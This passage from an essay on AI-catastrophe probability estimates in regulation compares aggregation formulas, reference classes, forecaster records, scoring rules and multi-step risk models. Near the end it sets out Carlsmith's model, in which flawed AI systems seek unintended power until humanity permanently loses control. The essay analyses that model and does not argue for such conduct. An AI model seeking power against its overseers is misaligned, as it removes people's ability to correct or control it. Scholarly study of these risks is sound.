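Grace also considers whether researchers who write 5% mean something far smaller, as the graduates' answers might suggest. Someone whose true guess was 0.0001%, but who felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as an attempt to express a tiny number. Those who had thought most about the subject, and so had more chances to compare it with other rare events, gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This is a good reason not to assume that specialists' estimates would collapse as the graduates' did. It does not make the specialists' figures accurate, and AI Impacts lists their inconsistency across wordings among the survey's most serious limitations. Grace and colleagues write in their paper that if small changes in wording move the answers a lot, even the combined answer to any one question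 is a poor guide to the truth. The results of the 2024 round were still unpublished when Grace wrote the FAQ.

### Three ways to combine the same answers

In the table, the 1,321 people who answered the general question about AI advances had a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If a legislature set a limit of 10%, the mean of these answers would exceed it, but the median would not.

A small example shows why. Suppose five advisers estimate the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by five:

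(0.01% + 0.1% + 1% + 10% + 50%) / 5 = 12.2%

The median is the middle estimate, 1%. A third formula, the geometric mean of odds, works with ratios. It first turns each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), so that 50% becomes 1 and 10% becomes 0.111. It then multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

(0.0001 × 0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0102

These odds convert to a probability of 0.0102 / 1.0102, or about 1%. If the law set its limit at 5%, the duty would apply under the arithmetic mean but not under the other two formulas.

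There is a reasonable case for each method. If exactly one of the five advisers has the right probability and you have no idea which, the arithmetic mean is correct because each adviser should get equal weight. It also suits cost-benefit analysis, where a small chance that the most worried adviser is right can dominate the expected harm. The median is simple to explain and does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. The geometric mean of odds changes in step with the advisers' odds when new evidence arrives. If a discovery triples every adviser's odds, the combined odds also triple, whereas the odds implied by the arithmetic mean in this example would less than double. For a yes-or-no event with equally weighted advisers, the geometric mean of odds is the same as logarithmic pooling, which Lohn considers better suited than averaging to experts who have assessed the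 same evidence.

Each formula also gives one kind of extreme answer unusual influence. More than four fifths of the 12.2% arithmetic mean comes from the adviser who said 50%. If twenty members of a 21-member panel say 0.5% and the last says 100%, the arithmetic mean is 5.2%, which is enough to cross a 5% limit. The geometric mean of odds gives that influence to extreme sceptics instead. If the adviser at 0.01% switches to one in a million, the combined estimate falls from 1% to 0.4%, while the arithmetic mean barely moves. A single answer of exactly zero makes the combined estimate zero, unless someone else says 100%. Some participants in the 2022 tournament answered exactly zero, so an official using this formula would have to discard such answers or replace them with a small number, and the choice of that number would affect the result.

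The median limits the influence of very high or very low estimates, which is an advantage in law, but it does so by discarding information that a legislature might care about. If eleven of 21 advisers say 1%, the median is 1% whether the other ten say 2% or 90%.

### Combining evidence instead of probabilities

One way to try to avoid these formulas is to ask experts how strong the evidence for catastrophe is rather than how probable catastrophe is. Lohn's three shares for catastrophe (C), no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I) make this possible. He calls C the Belief in catastrophe, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, and C + I its Plausibility.

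Lohn takes two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. Before combining them, an analyst has to decide what the other 85% and 80% mean. Perhaps the experts simply don't know. Their shares, in the order C, N, I, are then (0.15, 0, 0.85) and (0.20, 0, 0.80). If the two are independent, the only part left unknown is what both of them leave unknown:

Belief = 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32

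Both experts supply some evidence for catastrophe and neither supplies any against it, so the combined Belief is higher than either expert's own and the Plausibility is 1.

Alternatively, the experts may regard the remainder as evidence of safety, which makes their shares (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.20, 0.80, 0). They agree on catastrophe to the extent of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and on safety to the extent of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence for catastrophe meets the other's evidence against it. Dempster's rule, a standard method for combining such evidence, discards the conflict and rescales the rest:

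Belief = 0.03 / (1 − 0.29) = 0.042

The two experts gave 15% and 20%, but their combined estimate is about 4%. This is reasonable if each has separate evidence of safety, because two independent reasons for doubting a catastrophe are stronger than one. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03 but raises Plausibility to 0.32. A simple average of the original figures is 17.5%. With a limit of 10%, the legal result therefore depends on how an official interprets what the experts left unsaid and whether the official treats them as independent. Most AI experts have read much of the same literature, so treating them as independent would often be wrong.

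Trusting the experts less can nearly double the Belief in catastrophe. Lohn supposes that an analyst considers both experts only 30% reliable and moves the other 70% of each assessment into ignorance. If the experts' remainders count as evidence of safety, Dempster's rule then gives a Belief of 0.078, up from 0.042 before the discount. The Belief rises because the discount removes much of the experts' evidence against catastrophe. If a duty applied whenever Belief exceeded 5%, a regulator could trigger it by deciding that its advisers were unreliable.

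The method is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. The sceptical and concerned camps of 2023 began with probabilities 250 times apart, at 0.1% and 25%. Lohn shows that they could nevertheless have had identical Beliefs:

| | Belief (C) | Evidence against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Probability, C / (C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

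In this case both camps see the same slight evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics also see considerable evidence against it, while the concerned camp sees almost none and regards nearly everything as unknown. A regulator would then do better to examine the sceptics' reasons for reassurance than to commission more arguments for catastrophe. These shares are only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the participants for them. Lohn thinks the camps' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs differ too.

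Lohn concedes that experts may be worse at judging Belief than probability because they have had less practice, though they may be better at it if a source's reliability is easier to assess than the truth of its claims. He says policymakers should be as sceptical of these answers as they are of probabilities. He proposes continuing to ask experts for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. A regulator could easily ask these questions in a hearing without attaching a legal limit to the answers.

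### Fixing one wording and one formula in the statute

A legislature could settle these choices by writing a statute that sets the exact wording of the question, specifies the examples that go with it and requires regulators to use the median answer. Governments already rely on such conventions. Statisticians could define unemployment or inflation in several ways, but officials choose one definition and people plan around it.

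A fixed rule would stop an official from trying several wordings and publishing the most convenient result, and it would make successive years comparable. Karger points to the professional forecasts of inflation and growth that economists have collected since the 1960s, and hopes that regular forecasts of existential risk could show how opinion changes. A law might even require action only when the estimate doubled, whatever its level.

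The trend can also depend on the wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that AI researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. The mean for the general question about extinction or disempowerment went from 15.7% to 16.2%, which is practically no change given how few people answered that question in 2022. An official would have reported that the danger had fallen by more than a third if the law specified the first question, but that it had stayed the same if the law specified the second.

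A repeatable estimate can still be wrong every time. Economists can find and correct a persistent error in inflation forecasts because they eventually learn what inflation was. A panel estimating the chance of catastrophe by 2100 has no such check. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, accept that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict rare or unprecedented events. Testing wordings on the risks from lightning and bee stings would at least give a legislature a reason to prefer one, but it would not show that the preferred wording produces accurate estimates about AI.

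A fixed rule would only move the argument between developers and their critics to an earlier stage, when the legislature was drafting the rule. With estimates like the five above and a limit of 5%, developers would press for the median and their critics for the arithmetic mean, and both could find a statistician to support them. Choosing the formula before collecting the answers would help only a little, because both sides could already estimate from published surveys what each formula would produce.

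The fixed rule differs from an arbitrary legal line such as the voting age, because the legislature would choose both the limit and the formula that decides whether the panel's estimate is above it. With a voting age of 18, a birth certificate shows which side of the line a person is on. If a developer asked a court why the law uses the median, the government could say that the median is simple and hard to manipulate, but it could not show that the median comes closer to the true risk than another formula would.

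## Why past events and forecasting records do not settle the number

A government could defend its choice of panel, question wording and aggregation formula if it could check the resulting estimates against evidence. Forecasters can normally do this by looking up how often similar events have happened and how accurate their own earlier predictions were.

### Which past events to count

Car insurers start from a base rate, the frequency of past accidents among similar drivers. The drivers counted as similar are the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is uniquely correct, since an insurer could count every driver in a city or only those of a certain age. They suggest that this choice might shift an insurer's estimate by about 20%, which the business can tolerate. But they argue that no suitable class exists for human extinction caused by AI. People have proposed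 animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows whether a company will build an AI far more capable than humans or whether humans would lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a sense of how much the class matters. It estimates the chance of something that has never happened. Suppose you know nothing about the yearly chance of a catastrophe and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each quiet year makes the high values less believable. After n quiet years, the average over all the values, weighted by how believable they still are, is:

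chance next year = 1 / (n + 2)

The chance of at least one catastrophe in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). The table applies both formulas to three periods in which AI has caused no catastrophe, with 74 years left until the end of 2100.

| Years counted | n | Chance next year | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since AI became capable, taken as ten years | 10 | 8% | 87% |
| Since industrial technology began, taken as 1800 | 226 | 0.4% | 25% |
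| Since humans appeared | 300,000 | 0.0003% | 0.02% |

The highest yearly estimate is 25,000 times the lowest, although all three rest on the same fact, that no AI catastrophe has happened yet. The 87% estimate for the period to 2100 is not credible, because the rule starts from a 50% chance and ten years without a catastrophe are too few to bring it down far. The 0.02% estimate is not credible either, because AI did not exist for almost all of the 300,000 years it counts. If the legal limit were 5% by 2100, the first two classes would trigger the duty and the third would not.

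Mixing the classes doesn't help much, because the historical record gives no basis for choosing the weights. An analyst who gives the ten-year class a weight of 10% and human history the other 90% gets about 9% by 2100. Giving the ten-year class a weight of 1% lowers the result to 0.9%.

The step from a yearly chance to a chance by 2100 also needs care. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, give the usual formula for a yearly chance f that stays the same for T years:

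chance over T years = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 63.4% over a century, which is more than people often expect. A constant 8.3% a year would give 99.8% by 2100, instead of the 87% in the table. Laplace's rule gives the lower figure because it reduces the yearly estimate after each year without a catastrophe. An analyst therefore has to decide whether a decade without a catastrophe is evidence of safety. With AI it may not be, since next year's systems will differ from this year's.

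Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low. Only survivors can look back at the record, so they would find no human extinctions however high the risk had been. An airline's record of no crashes is better evidence of safety, because passengers on other airlines would be around to notice a crash.

### Why asteroids are different

Scientists estimate the chance of an asteroid impact that would end civilisation, although no human has ever seen one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the method. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts than any they have observed. To work out how large an impact would end civilisation, they use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests, which indicate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the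 sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

This works because small and large impacts come from the same physical process, and rocks do not adapt to defences. The same method fails for human behaviour, even with plenty of data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which attacks with higher death tolls were rarer by a predictable factor. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism over the next 50 years.

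Titotal advises readers not to take this number seriously. The attacks in the data span about three orders of magnitude, and the calculation extrapolates across another seven. A slight downward curve in the line would make the answer at least a thousand times smaller. The slope also changed considerably during the 50 years. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, so an analyst would have trouble fitting a line to them. Any such line would also describe today's systems, whereas the concern is about later ones.

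### Defending a number for a unique event

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the first superforecasters, thinks that people give up on reference classes too early. His example, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote, is the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) add that beliefs about such one-off events already underlie policy decisions, such as raising the minimum wage or brokering a trade deal with China.

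Tetlock's method works well when the reference classes give roughly similar estimates, or when forecasters get enough feedback to learn how to weigh them. Suppose the class of failed negotiations suggested a 30% chance of a Greek exit and the class of forced currency changes suggested 10%. A bank could plan for both estimates. The classes for AI give estimates that differ by factors of thousands, and a forecaster who weighs them badly may never find out. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly reply that events like the Greek case are at the far end of Tetlock's scale of uniqueness, and that extinction from AI is well beyond it.

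*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a more general defence. It argues that people cannot avoid judging how likely unique events are, and that percentages express these judgments better than words. Trips to Pluto and to the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely", but a space agency would want to know the difference. Alexander also answers the complaint that a number implies knowledge. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you suspect is biased if you have no idea which way. The number describes how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

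Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander about the principle. They object that the estimates for AI are bad and that governments may act on them. Alexander grants that people should treat probabilities about AI as less firm than those about politics. He thinks a low starting estimate is justified because the world has survived so many inventions, but he adds that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so counting inventions won't produce an exact figure.

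In conversation, a listener can ask what evidence supports an estimate and adjust for the answer, but a statute with a 5% limit makes no provision for that question. It would treat the two coins the same, although one more toss might change a careful person's estimate for the suspect coin and would leave the estimate for the fair coin at 50%.

Alexander's best evidence that such numbers mean something is the record of Samotsvety, a team of highly rated forecasters. The team is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as it predicts. When it gives events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen. A regulator might hope to skip the argument about reference classes and trust people with a record like that.

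### Who was right about the questions that have been answered

The 2022 tournament is a direct test of this idea because its participants forecast near-term events as well as catastrophes. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises how the participants did.

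Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, but AI results surprised them both. The table lists the probability each had given to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

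| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less wrong about AI. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. That ratio overstates their advantage, because all four outcomes reflected one surprise, how fast language models improved. A regulator who chose the experts for their record on AI would also be choosing the group that was further off on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and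 the median expert $3.50.

Other contests ranked the groups differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes forecasting competitions that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests, and did so again in the follow-up. AI experts underestimated it even more.

Forecasters do better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same forecasters were about right on tests overall, but expected too little revenue growth and too much public attention to AI.

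Longer-range forecasts have already begun to shift. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the vast majority of the Longitudinal Panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 both experts and superforecasters had, within nine months, raised their expectations of AI's impact.

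The tournament also compared people with two simple methods, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Individual forecasters did not beat either method. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the group beat the no-change method, but the group did not beat the trend method. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly. Neither method can usefully estimate the chance of a catastrophe without precedent. A no-change forecast would put the chance of human extinction at 0% every year, and would be correct until the year extinction happened.

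The most important result for a regulator is that the institute found no consistent difference in views about catastrophe when it sorted participants into four groups by accuracy. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero. If the most accurate participants had all given low estimates of long-run risk, or all high ones, a legislature could have followed them.

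That result rests on only 38 questions, so luck might hide a real connection. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says it takes about 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Many more of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Those answers may identify a group worth trusting more. For now, a minister who wants to pick advisers by their record has no evidence that good short-term forecasters are better judges of extinction risk.

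Some evidence suggests that knowledge of a subject improves forecasts over decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so Tetlock and colleagues treat the result mainly as a reason for further work. They had also chosen topics that gave forecasters a fair chance, where events were uncommon but happened often enough over 25 years to separate good forecasts from bad.

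### What a score can detect

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if a regulator waited for thousands of answers, it could not tell whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They give the example of someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the prediction, because being good at predicting elections is no evidence of being good at predicting alien landings. They also make a mathematical argument that applies even if forecasting skill carries over between subjects.

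Forecasts are usually scored in one of two ways. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse ones have negative scores.

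Suppose Ann and Ben forecast a disaster whose true chance is one in a million. Ann says 1%, Ben says one in a million, and it doesn't happen. Ann has exaggerated the danger ten-thousandfold, but her Brier penalty is only 0.01², or 0.0001. They then forecast an ordinary event that does happen. Ann says 71% and Ben says 70%, so her penalty is 0.0841 and his is 0.09. That advantage of 0.0059 is enough to offset 59 such exaggerations. The logarithmic score is stricter, but Ann still comes out ahead, losing about 0.010 on the disaster and gaining 0.014 on the ordinary event.

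Differences between real forecasters are much larger than Ann's penalty of 0.0001. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.081 and the language model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101, a gap 200 times the size of that penalty.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the point with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too, but reports 1% for anything less likely than that. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

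The size of these numbers follows from four steps. Write ε for G's floor, here 0.01.

1. Only a share ε of the events are less likely than the floor, so F and G differ on one event in a hundred.
2. On those events G's error is never more than ε. The Brier score squares it, which makes the average loss about ε²/3. The logarithmic loss shrinks more slowly, to about ε/4.
3. Spread over all events, G's disadvantage is therefore about ε³/3 per forecast under the Brier score and ε²/4 under the logarithmic score, or 0.0000003 and 0.000025.
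4. Luck moves scores far more than that. The variance of a single score is around 0.1, so the average over N forecasts varies by about √(0.1/N). To make this smaller than a disadvantage d, N has to grow in proportion to 1/d².

Squaring the disadvantages gives 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε = 0.01 and the constants left out, these are 10⁸ and 10¹². If G's floor were 0.1%, the first number would be ten thousand times larger and the second a million times larger.

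The argument is correct, but it depends heavily on the assumption that F and G forecast different sets of events. Luck on the 99% of events where they are equally good then outweighs the difference between them on the rest. If both answered the same questions, their scores on that 99% would be identical and cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either score. If the organisers asked only about events with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. If somebody gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated dangers and none happens, the forecasts are already suspect, because correct forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time.

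So enough testing can identify people who exaggerate rare dangers in general, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such a habit is undetectable. But a regulator would need to know whether they exaggerate the danger of an AI catastrophe. Testing this would require hundreds of independent events comparable to an AI catastrophe, and the lack of such events was the original difficulty.

Tetlock accepts much of this. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the tournaments that made superforecasters famous used questions about events that experts had judged 10% to 90% likely. They expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly. When they wrote, nobody had tested the methods on extreme risks.

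Even with ordinary events, skilled forecasters who want to miss very few must accept many false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues show this trade-off with approximate curves drawn from tournament results. To catch half of the events that will happen, superforecasters must accept false alarms on 16% of those that won't. To catch 99%, they must accept false alarms on 90%, and regular forecasters on 96%. A legislature that set a very low limit in order to miss almost no catastrophe would have to expect a similar rate of false alarms, and probably a higher one, because the curves describe a kind of question on which these forecasters have proven skill.

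### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Another problem is that forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored for decades, or at all if humanity goes extinct. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes ordinary forecasting tournaments as a poor fit for this subject, partly because feedback comes so slowly. The 2022 tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers.

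*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two teams that cannot communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. If you expect the other team to work hard and report what it finds, your best strategy is to do the same.

In one example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. Each can make no effort and say zero, do a quick search and say 100 million, or build a serious model and say 500 million. They win a prize if all three give the same answer, so they could win with no effort by all saying zero. But if everyone knows that one of them, Anna, always builds the serious model, the others can match her only by building it too. This result also depends on everyone who builds a serious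 model getting the same answer.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could earn a bonus for the best Brier scores, a second could earn it for coming close to the answers of a superforecaster panel, and a third had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which also took account of the ranges people gave, the first group did slightly better than the second. In another study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 American pandemic policies by their effect on deaths, and their rankings later held up reasonably well.

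These are good results for questions where work uncovers evidence, such as last week's oil price. With AI catastrophe, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings a forecaster closer to the truth, because there is so little evidence to find. The best way for a participant in a new tournament to predict the other team's answers may then be to take the public medians from the 2022 tournament and adjust them slightly. If participants did this, their answers would move closer together even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

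The method can also discourage people from using private information, because they earn more by ignoring it if the other team is unlikely to have it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, which make it more likely that someone on the other team has the information too. If each of 50 people on that team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But large teams would not help with an unpublished safety test that only a few employees of an AI company have seen, which is the kind of evidence a regulator would most want in the estimate.

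The hardest problem is a shared mistake, because if both teams overestimate the danger tenfold, everyone who shares the error is rewarded. Karger and colleagues rely on recruiting people with proven records to prevent this, but those records would help here only if they covered rare catastrophes, and no one has such a record.

### Errors in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the shared mistake is an overestimate. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easier to believe that AI could end it. They say a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. The forecasting community also overlaps with the effective altruism community, whose members worry about such risks. People rarely get evidence that would correct their views, so they tend to keep the ones they started with.

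Titotal describes another way people overestimate risks, which is to confuse not knowing the exact chance with thinking the chance is substantial. In Titotal's example, an imaginary friend named Ed is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed admits to knowing little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't erupt, so Ed says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 0.007%.

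Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push forecasts up. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on someone who says 0% to an event that then occurs, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of a range. This part of their case is less convincing. A forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%, which is the right probability for someone with those beliefs. It looks high only when compared with 0.1%, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

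The evidence for an upward bias is mostly about motives, which can also bias estimates downward. Titotal lists the wish to avoid frightening information and the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past as downward influences. The surveys of AI researchers give a little evidence against strong selection, since respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of advanced AI had the same 5% median as the rest. Where people have been able to check forecasts about AI, the larger errors have mostly been underestimates.

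Those underestimates concern a different part of the calculation from the suspected bias, so they do not cancel it out. Suppose a sceptic gives extremely capable AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it arrives. The total is 0.4%. If the sceptic has underestimated progress and such AI is certain to arrive, the total rises to 1%. The record of AI forecasts can correct the 40%, but it provides almost no evidence about the 1%, which is the kind of estimate Narayanan and Kapoor suspect of bias. A regulator who raised every estimate to make up for past surprises might correct one error and leave a larger one in place.

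Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Aryeh Englander, the commenter at AI Snake Oil who objects that uncertain estimates could be too low as well as too high, also doubts their claim that restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but Englander thinks they should also check that those policies would help if the risk were high.

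Tetlock has made the same objection to people at the opposite extreme. The risk theorist Nassim Taleb and others had dismissed superforecasting as useless for disasters and called for precaution against threats to the whole system. Tetlock and colleagues reply that some worst-case stories are silly, and that nobody can tell which without judging how likely they are. Otherwise, any group with a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. They ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Stockpiling masks would have made sense at 5%, 10% or 20%.

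Englander and Tetlock are right that a legislature must judge how likely a catastrophe is, whether it restricts AI or leaves it alone. That judgment can allow for error in both directions, as the decision to buy masks does, but a trigger cannot. A minister could not tell from the historical record or the forecasters' past scores whether the official estimate was too high or too low.

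## How model structure drives the result

Forecasters who have no comparable events can still break a catastrophe into steps, estimate how likely each one is and multiply the probabilities. That gives a developer more to challenge in court than a single figure would, because each step is a separate claim with its own evidence. But the result depends heavily on how the analyst divides the catastrophe into steps and handles uncertainty about each one.

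### Six steps to 5%

The best-known model of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for Open Philanthropy. It covers the period to 2070 and only one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. An aggregate probability would also need models of misuse, war and every other route.

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The outer columns show what happens if every probability shifts by ten percentage points, with a cap of 100%.

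| Step, by 2070 | Ten points lower | Carlsmith's figure | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
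| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **1.6%** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** |

Ten percentage points is a small error for judgments like these, yet the highest total is almost eight times the lowest. The example assumes that every step is wrong in the same direction, as might happen if the estimator is generally too optimistic or too pessimistic. If each step were equally likely to be ten points too high or too low, independently of the others, the errors would partly cancel, and about two thirds of the totals would fall between roughly 3% and 7%. A legal limit of 5% would still be in the middle of that range.

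Carlsmith's totals varied even more, from about 1% with low-end values at every step to about 40% with high-end values. Carlsmith's central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind. In May 2022, a year after the report was published, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gave only the new total, so a developer who wanted to challenge it would have to guess which steps had changed. Changes to the first two steps could account for most of the increase, since the total would be 9.9% if both were certain and the other four stayed the same.

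### How the number of steps matters

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, thinks that Carlsmith's figure is much too low and that the method is partly to blame. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares points out that people who try to be reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%. The product of n such steps is:

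(1/2)^n

If every step in an argument is given a 50% probability, multiplying them yields 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six, whatever the subject. Soares notes that Carlsmith's 5% estimate falls between the two, and worries that it mostly reflects the method.

Carlsmith had tried to keep the number of steps from skewing the estimate by adding a version with only three. Its figures were 65% for the AI systems being possible, 35% for safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% for the flawed ones causing an existential catastrophe. They multiply to 4.6%, close to the original result. But Carlsmith deliberately kept the versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps does not matter. Soares did not try to make the versions agree, and got 77% from quick figures for the three steps and 69% for the six. Soares took the drop as a sign that the extra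 steps had skewed this estimate too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example, in a 2016 Facebook post, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied them to get about 2%. By the time of the post, Trump had survived four stages. At 50% each, the remaining two would have left him a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and he won the nomination.

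Yudkowsky thinks Silver's main error was to estimate the later stages without considering what success in the earlier ones would imply. A candidate who wins the early states against expectations is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, which makes later wins more likely. Even people who know they should make this adjustment find it hard to imagine being surprised four times and to adjust enough. Other users of the method forget that there may be several ways to reach the same outcome. And because people avoid extreme probabilities, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

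The post also criticized the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had used many steps to estimate the chance that cryonics works, meaning that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman (2016) replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that every figure already assumed success at the earlier steps, and that the alternative routes to revival were too unlikely to matter. Kaufman had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before building the model what result would be high enough to justify signing up. Kaufman accepts one criticism, that the first version had so many categories for unnamed problems that together they implied a 75% chance of failure.

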